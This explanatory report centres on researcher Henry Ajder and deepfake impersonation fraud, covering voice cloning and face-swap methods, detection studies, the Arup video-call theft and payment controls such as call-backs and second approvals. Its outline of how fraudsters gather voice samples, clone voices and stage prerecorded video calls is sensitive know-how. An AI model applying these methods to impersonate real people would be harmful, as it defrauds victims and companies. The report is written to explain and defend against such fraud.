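# Henry Ajder on voice cloning, deepfake fraud and impersonation scams

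## Who is Henry Ajder, and how does a cloned voice or face become a fraud?

Henry Ajder is a British researcher, adviser and broadcaster who has studied deepfakes since 2018. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording of a person, made or altered with AI. Fraudsters use deepfakes to pose as people their victims trust. In executive impersonation, or CEO fraud, someone poses as a senior manager to get an employee to send money or information. In a family emergency scam, the caller poses as a relative in trouble, or as that relative's kidnapper, and asks for money. Both frauds existed long before AI could imitate anyone. AI has added voice cloning and face swaps. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them. A face swap replaces one person's face with another's in recorded or live video.

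A Reddit user coined the word "deepfake" in 2017 for face-swapped pornography. By June 2024, when Ajder gave an interview to TechInformed (2024), people were applying it to AI images, cloned voices and even ChatGPT's text, and Ajder said that it had no universally agreed definition. Any total of "deepfakes" therefore depends on which definition the people counting used.

Ajder came to the subject from philosophy, with an undergraduate degree from Warwick and a master's from Cambridge, according to Cambridge Advance Online's *Henry Ajder*. In *Henry Ajder*, a profile by Jesus College, Cambridge, where Ajder is a research associate, Ajder recalls seeing the first deepfakes in 2017 and forming "a deep conviction that AI-generated media would change the world". Ajder later led research at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that built software to detect deepfakes and was later renamed Sensity. The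 European Science-Media Hub's *Henry Ajder* gives the job title as Head of Communications and Research Analysis. In 2022 Ajder presented *The Future Will Be Synthesised*, a BBC Radio 4 series. Public discussion of deepfakes at the time was mostly about pornography and politics, and the series covered both. Rachel Cunliffe's New Statesman review described a first episode about a survivor of deepfake pornography, and another episode dealt with elections and the fake videos of Zelensky and Putin.

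While presenting the series, Ajder was Head of Policy and Partnerships at Metaphysic, a company that makes synthetic video. Ajder now runs Latent Space Advisory, which sells advice on AI to companies and governments. SXSW London's *Henry Ajder* lists Adobe, Meta, the UK government and the synthetic video company Synthesia among the clients. Ajder has worked both for companies that make synthetic media and for one that detects it, and an adviser on deepfakes gains when clients take deepfakes seriously. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2024* (2024) reported that Ajder, speaking at the London security conference Infosecurity Europe, praised C2PA, an Adobe-led standard that attaches a cryptographically secured record of origin to media, and said of such standards that "this is the way". Ajder had already advised Adobe by then, so the recommendation was not disinterested, though it may well be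 sound.

### What the 2019 report counted

Ajder's reputation rests largely on *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report that Deeptrace released in October 2019. The report counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, up 84% from 7,964 in the company's previous count in December 2018. It rounded this rise up to "almost 100%". Pornography made up 96% of the total. Websites devoted to deepfake pornography hosted 13,254 of the videos and mainstream pornography sites hosted another 802, which leaves 622 others.

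The 96% figure describes public deepfake videos in mid-2019. It does not measure how common fraud was compared with pornography as a use of the technology. The team searched the ten most popular pornography sites for the word "deepfake" and found the specialist sites through Google and links on forums. On YouTube, they counted only the output of channels that mostly published deepfakes, because a keyword search there mainly returned videos *about* deepfakes. A cloned voice on a telephone call leaves nothing on a website for a researcher to find, so the count could not have included voice fraud, however common it was.

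Ajder told IEEE Spectrum, for *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, that the 2019 census had other gaps. The team largely skipped the dark web, the hidden part of the internet where much criminal trade goes on, and stayed mostly within the English-speaking internet. Hany Farid, an expert on synthetic content at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that little in the report would surprise specialists, but saw "a lot of value" in the attempt. Later totals are far larger. BBC Radio 4's *Deep Fakes* (2026) put the number of deepfakes shared online at eight million in 2025, up from about half a million in 2023. Without a method behind it, that figure can't be compared with the 2019 census.

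The two pages on fraud and related deception include two cases of fake profiles with synthetic photographs. "Maisy Kinsley", supposedly a senior Bloomberg journalist, approached investors who were betting against Tesla's shares, and several of them said the account had tried to extract personal information. "Katie Jones", supposedly a researcher at an American think tank, connected with government staff on LinkedIn, and experts believed the account belonged to a foreign spying operation.

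The third case became a standard reference in the field. In March 2019 the chief executive of an unnamed British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like the head of its German parent company, with the same accent and manner of speaking, and wired $243,000 to a supplier in Hungary at the caller's request. The story came from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, which covered the loss. Nobody released a recording, and a gifted mimic would explain the facts equally well. Ajder and colleagues wrote that they had seen "no concrete evidence" that the audio in this or similar reported cases was synthetic.

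They concluded that deepfakes were giving criminals "new sophisticated capabilities to enhance social engineering and fraud". Social engineering means getting past security by deceiving a person instead of breaking into a computer. Two sets of profile pictures and an unproven telephone call were thin support for that claim in 2019. Ajder told TechInformed five years later that there had been "extensive cases" of voice fraud that year, and added that the evidence often stays private. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check.

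The report's evidence on supply is stronger, because the team saw the offers directly. It found sellers who charged $10 per 50 words of custom cloned speech and $30 for a custom face-swap video, and online services with prices from $2.99 a video. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Deepfake as a service' sees 39% spike in dark web conversations*, later reported growing discussion of such services and experts' fears that they would feed the next wave of "fake boss" scams, although conversations are a weak proxy for crimes. Still, fraud is no longer a marginal part of the subject. *Deepfake Defences* (2024), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, groups the harms as deepfakes that "demean, defraud and disinform".

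### How the techniques work

Impersonators have four main techniques to choose from, and each demands different raw material.

Text-to-speech cloning software extracts the recognisable features of a target's voice from a recording, then reads out any text the fraudster supplies in that voice. The recording can be as short as 30 seconds, according to the Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes*. Legitimate businesses also sell voice cloning. *Deepfake It 'til You Make It*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes ordinary subscription services, one of them priced at $9.99 a month, that let customers narrate a whole audiobook in their own cloned voice. Text-to-speech is harder to use in conversation because someone has to supply each reply as text, but this is becoming less of a problem as other commercial services connect synthetic voices to conversational AI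 that talks to people in real time.

In live voice conversion, the fraudster talks into a microphone and software makes the voice sound like the target's while keeping the words and most of the timing. This requires a sample of the target's voice, a computer fast enough to avoid awkward delays, and a speaker who can act. To impersonate a finance director, for example, the speaker has to supply the director's vocabulary, habits and knowledge of the business, because the software only imitates the sound of the voice.

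A lip-sync deepfake needs an existing video of the target talking and a new audio track. The software redraws the mouth to match the new words. The audio is often a cloned voice, and the Cairo Review describes the combination of lip-syncing and voice cloning as a common way to put celebrities and politicians into scam videos.

A face swap replaces a performer's features with the target's, from eyebrows to chin and from cheek to cheek, while the body and movements remain the performer's. It requires images of the target and footage or a live camera feed of the performer. One service that Ajder and colleagues found in 2019 required 250 photographs and two days of processing. In June 2024 Ajder spoke of "some early reports" of face swapping in real time. By January 2026 the World Economic Forum's Cybercrime Atlas had warned that criminals used face-swapping tools to get past financial companies'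 remote identity checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *World Economic Forum*.

A face swap does not change the voice, so a fraudster on a video call has to imitate both face and voice and keep them in sync. A phone call requires only a voice imitation, and Ajder considers voice "by far the most potent deepfake type".

### From the choice of target to the payment

The call to the British energy company is a useful guide to the order of events, whether or not a machine produced the voice.

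A fraudster first chooses someone who can move money and someone whom that person will obey or rush to help. In the energy case, these were the head of a subsidiary and the head of its parent company. In a family emergency scam, they might be a grandparent and a grandchild. CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime* points out that fraudsters typically imitate voices the listener already knows, such as those of colleagues, relatives and celebrities. This stage requires ordinary research into who reports to whom or who is related to whom, but no voice cloning.

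Next, the fraudster collects recordings. Senior managers speak at conferences and give interviews, and private people post videos of themselves and their children. One clip may be enough, because the sample only needs to be 30 seconds long. The fraudster first uses AI at this stage, to turn the clip into a working clone.

A cloned voice helps a fraudster mainly at the moment of contact, when a stranger claiming to be the boss would otherwise have to overcome doubt. The victim hears the boss's voice and accepts the caller's identity before thinking to question it. The British chief executive recognised the voice, believed it and complied. Deepfaked faces can work the same way. ASIS International's *Putting Generative AI to Use for Crime* recounts how an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent $25 million to fraudsters after a call with a deepfaked finance chief and other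 staff.

The fraudster then applies pressure with old methods, such as claiming that a payment must go out today, or that a daughter is in a police cell and nobody else must be told. This is meant to keep the victim in the conversation, away from colleagues and other sources of information. A cloned voice makes the story easier to believe, and distress in a familiar voice may frighten a parent more than any wording could. But the script, the deadline and the demand for secrecy would work the same way if a human impressionist made the call.

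The payment stage again involves no AI. Somebody has to own the account that receives the money, then move the money on before the bank or the police react. In the energy case, the $243,000 went from Hungary to several other places, and investigators had not identified the culprits when Ajder and colleagues wrote about it.

So a clone lets a fraudster seem to be a particular person but solves none of the fraudster's other problems. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes, social engineering working together to 'break human judgment'* (2025) attributes the spread of deepfakes into the mainstream to tools that make them cheap and easy to produce. Fraudsters can now buy the ability to impersonate a known voice, which once required a rare talent.

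### The "perverse customer journey" and "AI tax havens"

If fraudsters buy or download their tools, someone might stop them before they call a victim. Ajder calls the path they follow the "perverse customer journey". The World Economic Forum's *Henry Ajder* presents it as a framework for understanding how bad actors can misuse generative AI and where others can most effectively intervene. The name borrows from marketing, where a customer journey is the steps from first hearing of a product to using it. By analogy, a fraudster has to discover a tool, get access to it and use it, and each step offers a chance to intervene. Ajder has favoured intervening early, telling the European Science-Media Hub, "We need to make finding and accessing these tools as difficult as possible". Ofcom's own scheme, which sorts responses into prevent, embed, detect and enforce, also starts before the harm occurs.

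The DeepNude case in the 2019 report shows the limits of restricting access to software. DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, went on sale on 23 June 2019. Its makers withdrew it within days, after a journalist's article brought a flood of visitors. Other people repackaged and shared the software, and two new websites soon offered what they called improved versions. Ajder and colleagues concluded that the app had been beyond its makers' control from the moment the public could download it. The same reasoning applies to any voice-cloning program whose code is already public. Technical obstacles can still put off people without the skills to overcome them, but they will do much less to stop a determined group with a programmer. In 2019 many deepfake apps were unsuitable for amateurs because they needed programming knowledge and a powerful graphics processor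 to work well, although step-by-step tutorials and software updates were already making them easier to use.

National borders weaken the approach further. In his Infosecurity Europe speech of June 2024, Ajder warned of "the equivalent of AI tax havens", countries that deliberately pass no AI legislation to attract investment and so become home to irresponsible products with effects worldwide. Without some international agreement on rules, a voice-cloning company facing strict duties in one country could move to another and keep serving the same customers. *AI regulation*, a 2025 law article, similarly predicts that the United States and the European Union will neither fully harmonise their rules nor succeed in imposing them on everyone else, because too much is at stake for other countries. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares AI developers to merchants who docked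 a little further along the coast to escape a king's tax.

Given these arguments, rules will probably differ from place to place, but it does not follow that any government has set out to attract the makers of cloning tools. Ajder raised this as a concern about the future. Fraudsters may not need such a haven. The subscription services that Trend Micro describes are ordinary businesses with legitimate customers. The energy company fraud involved a victim in Britain, an impersonated executive in Germany and a bank account in Hungary, all countries that had laws against fraud.

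## Can people or software recognise a cloned voice?

In June 2024, Ajder ranked voice as the most potent type of deepfake when asked about a fake recording of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London. Ajder explained to TechInformed that an audio file holds much less information than a video, so listeners have "less to go on". He also said that people are visual creatures who judge what they see much better than what they hear.

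Clones can also fool software. Some banks identify telephone customers with speaker verification software, which compares the caller's voice with a stored sample. In European Business Magazine's *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, an undated interview apparently from about 2024, Ajder mentioned reports of people using clones of other people's voices to get into bank accounts, but named no bank. RTÉ's *All you need to know about voice spoofing and audio deepfakes* also warns that synthetic voices can deceive these systems. The software checks whether the voice matches the customer's, and a good clone does. Checking whether a machine produced the voice requires a separate detector.

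### What listeners can hear

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether people can tell whose voice they are hearing and whether they can tell if it is a machine, which are separate questions. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month.

In the identity test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were synthetic. When a pair consisted of a real voice and its clone, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. When a pair consisted of two real speakers with similar voices, the median listener wrongly answered "same person" in only 11% of pairs, so listeners were not just giving that answer every time. Another 300 people heard single clips and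 judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They were right about 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would score 50%.

The identity test is closer to a fraud, because a victim normally wonders who is calling, not whether the voice is synthetic. It still differs from a call that seems to come from a relative or a boss, because the listeners didn't know the speakers and the clips averaged about five seconds. More listening time might not help. Longer clips made people better at telling real voices from synthetic ones, but in the identity test people gave more "same person" answers to longer clips.

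Listeners in an earlier study did somewhat better. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played real and synthetic speech in English and Mandarin to 529 people, who spotted 73% of the deepfakes. The two tests used different software, speakers and clips, and Mai and colleagues had only one speaker in each language, so the fall from 73% to 60.8% may not reflect two years of progress in cloning.

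Results from 2026 vary widely. In *VIPBench* (2026), a much larger identity test with 1,290 listeners, clones scored 0.59 for being heard as their source speaker, compared with 0.26 for real recordings of two different people. The clones were far more convincing than a stranger's voice, but apparently less convincing than the ones Barrington and colleagues made.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) asked 22 participants to classify 16 clips of human and synthetic voices reading the same opening lines from scam calls about a bank, taxes, a lottery and a prize. They got 37.5% right, often with moderate or high confidence. That is worse than guessing, but the exact figure is unreliable because the study had so few participants and used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers. The synthetic voices were also stock voices that didn't imitate specific people.

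Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) report the best human scores in *What I See is What I Hear*. They tested 80 people in person, 31 of them with normal hearing, and each person judged 30 video clips. When only the sound was fake, the hearing participants caught 90.3% of the fakes. They also wrongly flagged 11.2% of the genuine clips. The 17 d/Deaf participants flagged the clips with fake sound about as often as real ones, so the sound evidently gave the fakes away. This is evidence that some people can still hear a clone. But the participants knew that they were looking for fakes, and a victim on the telephone has had no such warning.

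### Is a fake voice harder to catch than a fake video?

None of these results can establish Ajder's ranking. That requires testing both audio and video on the same people, or at least in the same experiment, as two large studies did.

In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) report five experiments with 2,215 people, mostly using real and fake speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Actors supplied the fake voices in the first experiment, while later experiments used text-to-speech software trained on the two presidents' voices. *As Good as a Coin Toss* describes a survey in which 1,276 people judged clips presented like a social media feed.

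| Share of correct answers | Audio only | Silent video | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, voices by actors | 81% | 64% | 86% |
| Groh and colleagues, text-to-speech voices | 65% | 62% (with subtitles) | 74% |
| *As Good as a Coin Toss* | 53.7% | 50.7% | 54.5% |

In every row, people did worse with audio alone than with video and sound together. That fits Ajder's point that a voice recording gives people less to check, although the gap in *As Good as a Coin Toss* is under one percentage point. The table does not support his other reason, that people judge pictures better than sounds, because silent video came last each time. Video with sound seems to be easier to judge because people can check both at once.

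The best evidence for Ajder's view comes from an experiment in which Groh and colleagues showed or played speeches to 200 people and asked what came to mind, without mentioning fakes. Participants voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the fake videos with sound, but only 13.0% of the fake audio clips. They were also suspicious of 8.6% of the *real* audio clips, so the fake voices raised only slightly more suspicion than real ones. A scam victim who answers the phone is in much the same position, since nobody has suggested that the voice might be synthetic.

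Ajder's ranking therefore holds when a voice alone is compared with a video with sound, at least for political speeches. No similar experiment has compared a familiar colleague's cloned voice on a live phone call with their swapped face on a live video call.

### How well do detectors work?

Despite having worked for Deeptrace, Ajder is cautious about detectors. He told TechInformed that no detection tool "gets it right every time" and that the hard part is building detection that is "robust over time". A detector learns from examples to recognise the traces that voice generators leave in a recording. A new generator may leave different traces, which the detector has not learned to recognise.

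Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this problem in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. They collected 56.5 hours of audio and 45 hours of video that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, on social media or through the free checking service TrueMedia.org. They ran detectors on this material and compared the scores with the same detectors' scores on older academic collections.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real recording. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Three freely available audio detectors had scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on a dataset from 2019. On the 2024 recordings they scored 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58, an average fall of 48%. The RTÉ article reports that its writers' own detector was over 90% accurate on the same family of 2019 recordings. Given the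 results of Chandra and colleagues, such a score is a poor guide to how well a detector will recognise current clones.

The open detectors improved a great deal when the team retrained them on 60% of the new collection. The best audio detector reached 86% accuracy on the rest. Background music still cut the retrained audio detectors' accuracy by about 18%, and they also did worse on non-English speech. A company that relies on a detector therefore has to keep retraining it on new fakes, which is Ajder's point about robustness over time.

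Commercial detectors did better. The best audio detector was 89% accurate and caught 84% of the fakes, while the best video detector was 78% accurate. Software may therefore be better at judging voices than videos, whereas Ajder ranks the two the other way round for people. But the audio score is probably too high, because the team relied partly on commercial detectors to label some of the test recordings. When they could not trace a suspicious recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed that it was fake.

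*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports tests of a newer system, run by the system's own developers, on the collection's images and videos. On 814 video clips, the system had a higher AUC than the best commercial detector in the original study (0.822 against 0.79) but lower accuracy (73.0% against 78%). This is slow progress against fake videos from 2024, and fraudsters have had two years since then to find better tools.

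Specialised detection software is imperfect, but *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) concludes from a review of earlier research that people perform considerably worse. Ajder also accepts that some companies detect fake voices well, citing Pindrop, an American company that screens calls to businesses. He said Pindrop had promised to pay up to $1 million if its system failed and a customer lost money.

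### Pindrop's warranty and the problem of false alarms

The warranty is narrower than Ajder's summary suggests. Pindrop says it covers losses on eligible calls to a business's contact centre or automated phone menu, up to a maximum that depends on the number of calls in the business's annual subscription. The business must also have confirmed the fraud and reimbursed the account holder, according to a datasheet from Pindrop (2025). A bank could claim if a fraudster used a customer's cloned voice to empty an account through its call centre. The warranty does not cover a finance clerk who gets a call from a fake boss, or a parent who gets one from a fake daughter.

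A company would not offer such a warranty if it expected to pay out often, so the offer shows some confidence, but it is not a measure of how many fakes the system misses. Biometric Update's *Pindrop claims up to 99% accuracy detecting synthetic voice fraud* reported the company's own figure in May 2024. Chandra and colleagues tested detectors from Pindrop and other suppliers later that year, and no commercial detector reached 90%. Their contracts prevented them from publishing each supplier's results, so Pindrop's score is unknown. The test recordings came largely from social media, and a system built for call centres may do better on telephone calls.

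The warranty also doesn't compensate anyone for false alarms, which can be a bigger nuisance than missed fakes. In a hypothetical example, a bank receives 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine calls. It therefore catches 95 fakes and misses five, but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine calls. Fewer than 1% of its 10,094 alarms are for cloned voices.

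The detector in this example is better than any in the 2024 benchmark, but nearly all of its alarms are false because genuine callers far outnumber fraudsters. For about half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only one genuine call in 10,000, or fakes would have to be much more common. If 10,000 of the million calls were fake, the same detector would catch 9,500 of them and raise 9,900 false alarms.

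An alarm can still be useful. The bank has narrowed a million calls to about 10,000 and can ask those callers for another proof of identity, though it can't sensibly treat each of them as a criminal. Human listeners with the 11.2% error rate of the hearing participants in the study by Pasternak and colleagues would do worse, accusing about 112,000 honest callers.

### Can people learn to hear the difference?

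In the TechInformed interview, Ajder advised companies to make employees aware that this kind of fraud is possible and "happening at scale". Ajder did not propose teaching them to listen for particular flaws in a voice, and most evidence suggests that such training would achieve little.

Mai and colleagues found that hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand improved listeners' scores only slightly. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, people who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media were right 51.9% of the time, against 51.1% for those who had never come across it. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found only modest gains from brief training or feedback. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that after brief training, listeners' brains responded differently to real and synthetic voices, but the listeners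 got no better at telling them apart. The researchers hope that more specialised training could teach people to use those differences.

By contrast, in one experiment that Groh and colleagues cite, media literacy training raised accuracy at judging videos by 24 percentage points among 94 participants. But the test contained 25 deepfakes and only four real videos, so anyone whom the training made more suspicious of every video would have scored higher.

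Teaching people to listen for flaws is also unreliable because fraudsters can remove them or add features that make the voice sound human. Participants in the study by Bhatti and colleagues listened for pauses, filler words and emotion to try to identify the human speakers, but the researchers had simply typed "uh" and "um" into the scripts that the synthetic voices read.

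## What happened at Arup and other companies, and what does Ajder advise businesses to do?

Neither people nor software can reliably recognise a clone, so a company needs payment procedures that still work when an employee believes the caller. In January 2024 fraudsters took HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) from Arup, a British engineering and design company with about 18,000 staff, by deceiving one employee on a video call.

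### How the Arup fraud unfolded

In mid-January a finance employee at Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The message called for a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee suspected phishing, in which someone impersonates a trusted sender to get money or information.

The fraudsters then invited the employee to a group video call. Police told Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2024), that the employee was the only real person on it. The other participants looked and sounded like colleagues, and Dezeen, citing CNN, reported that seeing them ended the employee's doubts.

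The supposed finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions for transfers, then ended it in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. In the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to legislators in June 2024, security secretary Tang Ping-keung said the fraudsters sent further payment instructions by instant message. They also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more credible to staff in Hong Kong, and told other employees to attend the group meeting.

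Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. The fraud came to light when the employee checked with head office in the UK (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*, Fortune). Police received a report on 29 January.

Arup (2024) later put the cost of the fraud and associated expenses at £25.4 million. The HK$200 million lost was worth roughly £20 million at the time, so the associated expenses apparently came to about £5 million.

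### A recording, not a conversation

Some retellings make the video call sound like a real meeting. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) describes colleagues joining "to discuss details" and the employee authorising the transfers after "thorough discussion".

Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent of police, described a simpler scam to reporters in February 2024. Chan said the fraudsters had recorded the fake videos in advance and the videos involved no dialogue with the victim, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The fraudsters had found video and audio on YouTube of the people they imitated, Chan said. Tang likewise said in the June answer that the meeting was a recording and that the employee and the fraudster had not interacted.

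A recording cannot answer questions, which would explain why the fake finance chief did the talking, found a pretext to leave and completed the scam by text. The scheme also depended on the employee not interrupting. It is unclear whether the one-to-one video calls were recordings too.

The Arup case is therefore good evidence that criminals in early 2024 didn't need several live deepfakes at once to commit this kind of fraud, but only weak evidence that they could run them. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, told the World Economic Forum (2025) that someone with "very little technical skill" could copy a voice, an image or even a video.

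The method was used again more than three months after police publicised the first fraud. On 20 May 2024, an employee of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the finance chief at a UK head office. In a video conference that followed, lasting nearly 30 minutes, the supposed boss told the employee to send almost HK$4 million to a local account. Police believed that this fraudster had also altered public videos and played them during the meeting.

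### What came of the investigation

Police had made no arrests when they announced the case in February 2024, and Dezeen reported no arrests in May, when Arup identified itself as the victim. The case was still open in June. In December, the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21* listed three deepfake fraud cases for January to November 2024. It described only one as solved, a separate scheme in which a criminal syndicate used deepfakes in online dating to sell cryptocurrency investments. Police arrested 27 people in that case. Police do not appear to have announced any arrests in the Arup case since then.

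Arup described the incident as resolved in its accounts for the year to March 2025 and recorded no further exceptional cost, according to the trade magazine Building. That could mean that an insurer paid, that a bank recovered some of the money or that there were no more bills, but it doesn't mean that anyone caught the fraudsters.

### What proves that AI was used?

Ajder said in June 2024 that companies often keep the evidence private, and that is true to some degree of all the best-known cases.

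The evidence that fraudsters used AI is strongest for Arup. An Arup spokesperson confirmed to Prakash that "fake voices and images were used", and the police independently said the same. Arup's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025) adds that the criminals also used fake signatures, which most coverage leaves out. But neither the police nor the company appears to have released footage of the call, and the police said only how they believed the fraudsters had made it. "I believe the fraudster downloaded videos in advance," Chan said, in remarks that Tech Monitor quoted. A company might prefer to say that a deepfake fooled it, because that sounds less careless than falling for an email. The police had no such motive, so it is reasonable to accept that the fraudsters used AI, even if the technical details remain uncertain.

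The evidence for the 2019 call to the British energy company is much weaker, as there is no recording to support the insurer's account. IT Pro's *Preventing deepfake attacks*, which gives the loss as €220,000, relies on a Wall Street Journal story.

Two impersonation attempts failed in 2024. In May, fraudsters used a deepfake of Mark Read, chief executive of the advertising group WPP, according to Tech Monitor. At the carmaker Ferrari, someone imitated the voice of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, until the person on the call asked a question that only Vigna could answer. The World Economic Forum describes the voice as a clone, but a talented impressionist could have made the call, and the question would have exposed an impressionist just as well. No recording of either attempt seems to be public.

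In the largest of these cases, which became public in autumn 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with impersonating executives and lawyers to steal about $129 million (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). The alleged victims include companies, hospitals and banks, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), whose headline figure is presumably in Australian dollars.

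Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, describes the alleged method. A caller posing as a managing director tells someone in accounts about a confidential deal and says that the firm's solicitors will be in touch. A caller posing as a solicitor then gives them the bank details. The reported losses include about $11.5 million from a British technology company, $5.2 million from a pet food company in Florida, nearly $5 million from a hospital system in Missouri and about $4.6 million from a mutual fund company in Massachusetts. These four losses make up about a fifth of the total.

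The US Attorney in charge, Jamie McDonald, said the three had used AI "to impersonate real people and deceive corporate executives". This allegation is more formal than a company's statement to a journalist, but no court has convicted any of the three on these charges, and lawyers for one of them deny them. Extradition requests were pending in late November. Even a trial might not establish how the voices were made, because prosecutors can prove wire fraud without proving that software produced a voice.

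The lack of evidence also makes it hard to say how common these frauds are. IT Pro cites a 2023 survey of more than 1,000 people responsible for fraud detection, in which 37% of businesses reported deepfake voice fraud and 29% reported deepfake video fraud. Hong Kong police, who began counting deepfake frauds separately in 2023, had recorded three by the end of May 2024, one of them a loan scam. The two counts cover different things in different places, and many victims never go to the police. But a business that has lost money to a convincing caller usually cannot establish whether the voice was synthetic, so the survey's percentages probably include a lot of guesswork. Public cases alone could not have shown that this kind of fraud was "happening at scale", as Ajder said in 2024, though he may well have been right.

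### What Ajder advises

Ajder does not appear to have commented publicly on Arup. The advice Ajder gave TechInformed in June 2024 was in response to a question about a failed extortion attempt that used the cloned voice of an advertising agency's boss. The interviewer didn't name the company, but the description fits WPP.

Ajder told businesses to start with the precautions they would take against phishing. Staff should check that the email is correct, and there should be "several points of contact". For large transfers, Ajder suggested contingency plans and a checklist that several people complete before the money goes out. Employees should also know that this kind of fraud exists. Ajder described this as "due diligence" and warned that there was "no super quick fix".

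Ajder's advice, given in a single interview answer, leaves open some details that the Arup case shows are important. He did not say who the several people should be or what they should check. "Several points of contact" could mean several colleagues who can confirm a request, or several ways of reaching the person who made it.

### Where the advice could have stopped the Arup fraud

Ajder has not applied these measures to Arup. The comparison that follows is this report's inference from the published facts.

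The first chance to detect the fraud came with the message in mid-January. Arup said that none of its internal systems had been compromised, which suggests that the message came from outside and not from the finance chief's real account. Checking the full address might have exposed it, but fraudsters can disguise an address, and police have not said what this one looked like. The employee was already suspicious of the message, but settled those suspicions by joining a call that the fraudsters had arranged.

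**Several points of contact.** At this stage, the employee could probably have stopped the fraud with a call-back, which means ending the contact and reaching the supposed person on a number or channel already known to be theirs. The fraud came to light when the employee eventually checked with head office. If the employee had checked before the first transfer, Arup would probably have lost nothing.

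Ajder's "several points of contact" protect a company only if the employee finds the contact details independently, for instance in the company's own directory, because fraudsters can supply several channels of their own. In Hong Kong, the fraudsters contacted staff by email, WhatsApp, group video and one-to-one video, and each new contact seemed to confirm the last. In the alleged American scheme, a fake lawyer similarly backed up a fake chief executive.

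**A checklist across several people** had the most opportunities to work. The employee made the 15 transfers over about a week, and they averaged more than HK$13 million (about $1.7 million) each. A second person who had to approve each one would have had 15 chances to ask why the Hong Kong office was paying such sums to five accounts for a secret deal. Arup has not published its approval rules for January 2024, so it is unclear whether it lacked such a check or the fraudsters got around one.

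The fraudsters could have got around a badly designed check in two ways. They told other employees to attend the video meeting, and a second approver who had watched the same fake finance chief might have been convinced too. They also used fake signatures. Arup has not said what the signatures were on, but if a payment needs only a form signed by a senior manager, a forger can supply one. The second approver should therefore be someone outside the original conversation, who contacts the person requesting the payment instead of relying on a document.

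The second check would also have to apply when someone demands secrecy. A clerk who believes the finance chief has forbidden any discussion of a deal may feel unable to involve a colleague. If company rules allow nobody, including the finance chief, to waive the check, the clerk can follow them without seeming to accuse a superior of lying.

**Telling staff that the fraud exists** may help, but it is the least dependable of the four measures. The employee was suspicious of the email but stopped doubting after the video call. Someone who knew that fraudsters could fake a whole group of colleagues might have stayed suspicious for longer. In January 2024 few people had reason to know this, and the police called the case one of the first of its kind in the city. The second fraud still happened in May, after news of the first, although there is no way to know whether that employee had heard about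 it.

### Are these just ordinary payment controls?

Arguably, none of this advice is specific to deepfakes. Accountants recommended second approvals and call-backs long before voice cloning, and the same measures stop a fraudster who only sends emails. Ajder largely accepts this, comparing the precautions to those against phishing.

Other cases support the sceptic. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) describes how the chief executive of a Singapore-based company transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after fraudsters posed as its chairman on WhatsApp. That is more than Arup lost, and posing as someone on WhatsApp doesn't require a cloned voice. Heaton argues that the alleged $129 million fraud worked because companies let a convincing voice authorise a payment, not because the fakes were perfect. Heaton writes for a technology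 consultancy and has an interest in selling companies better procedures, but the argument fits what happened at Arup. Arup responded to the fraud by reviewing its governance and processes.

The objection is right about which controls work, but it leaves out how employees decide when to use them. Before deepfakes, an employee who doubted an email could sensibly treat a video call with the boss as proof. The Arup employee did something close to that, which would have been good practice a few years earlier. Companies now have to tell staff that recognising a face or voice on an incoming call doesn't count as verification, and that rule makes little sense to anyone who doesn't know about deepfakes.

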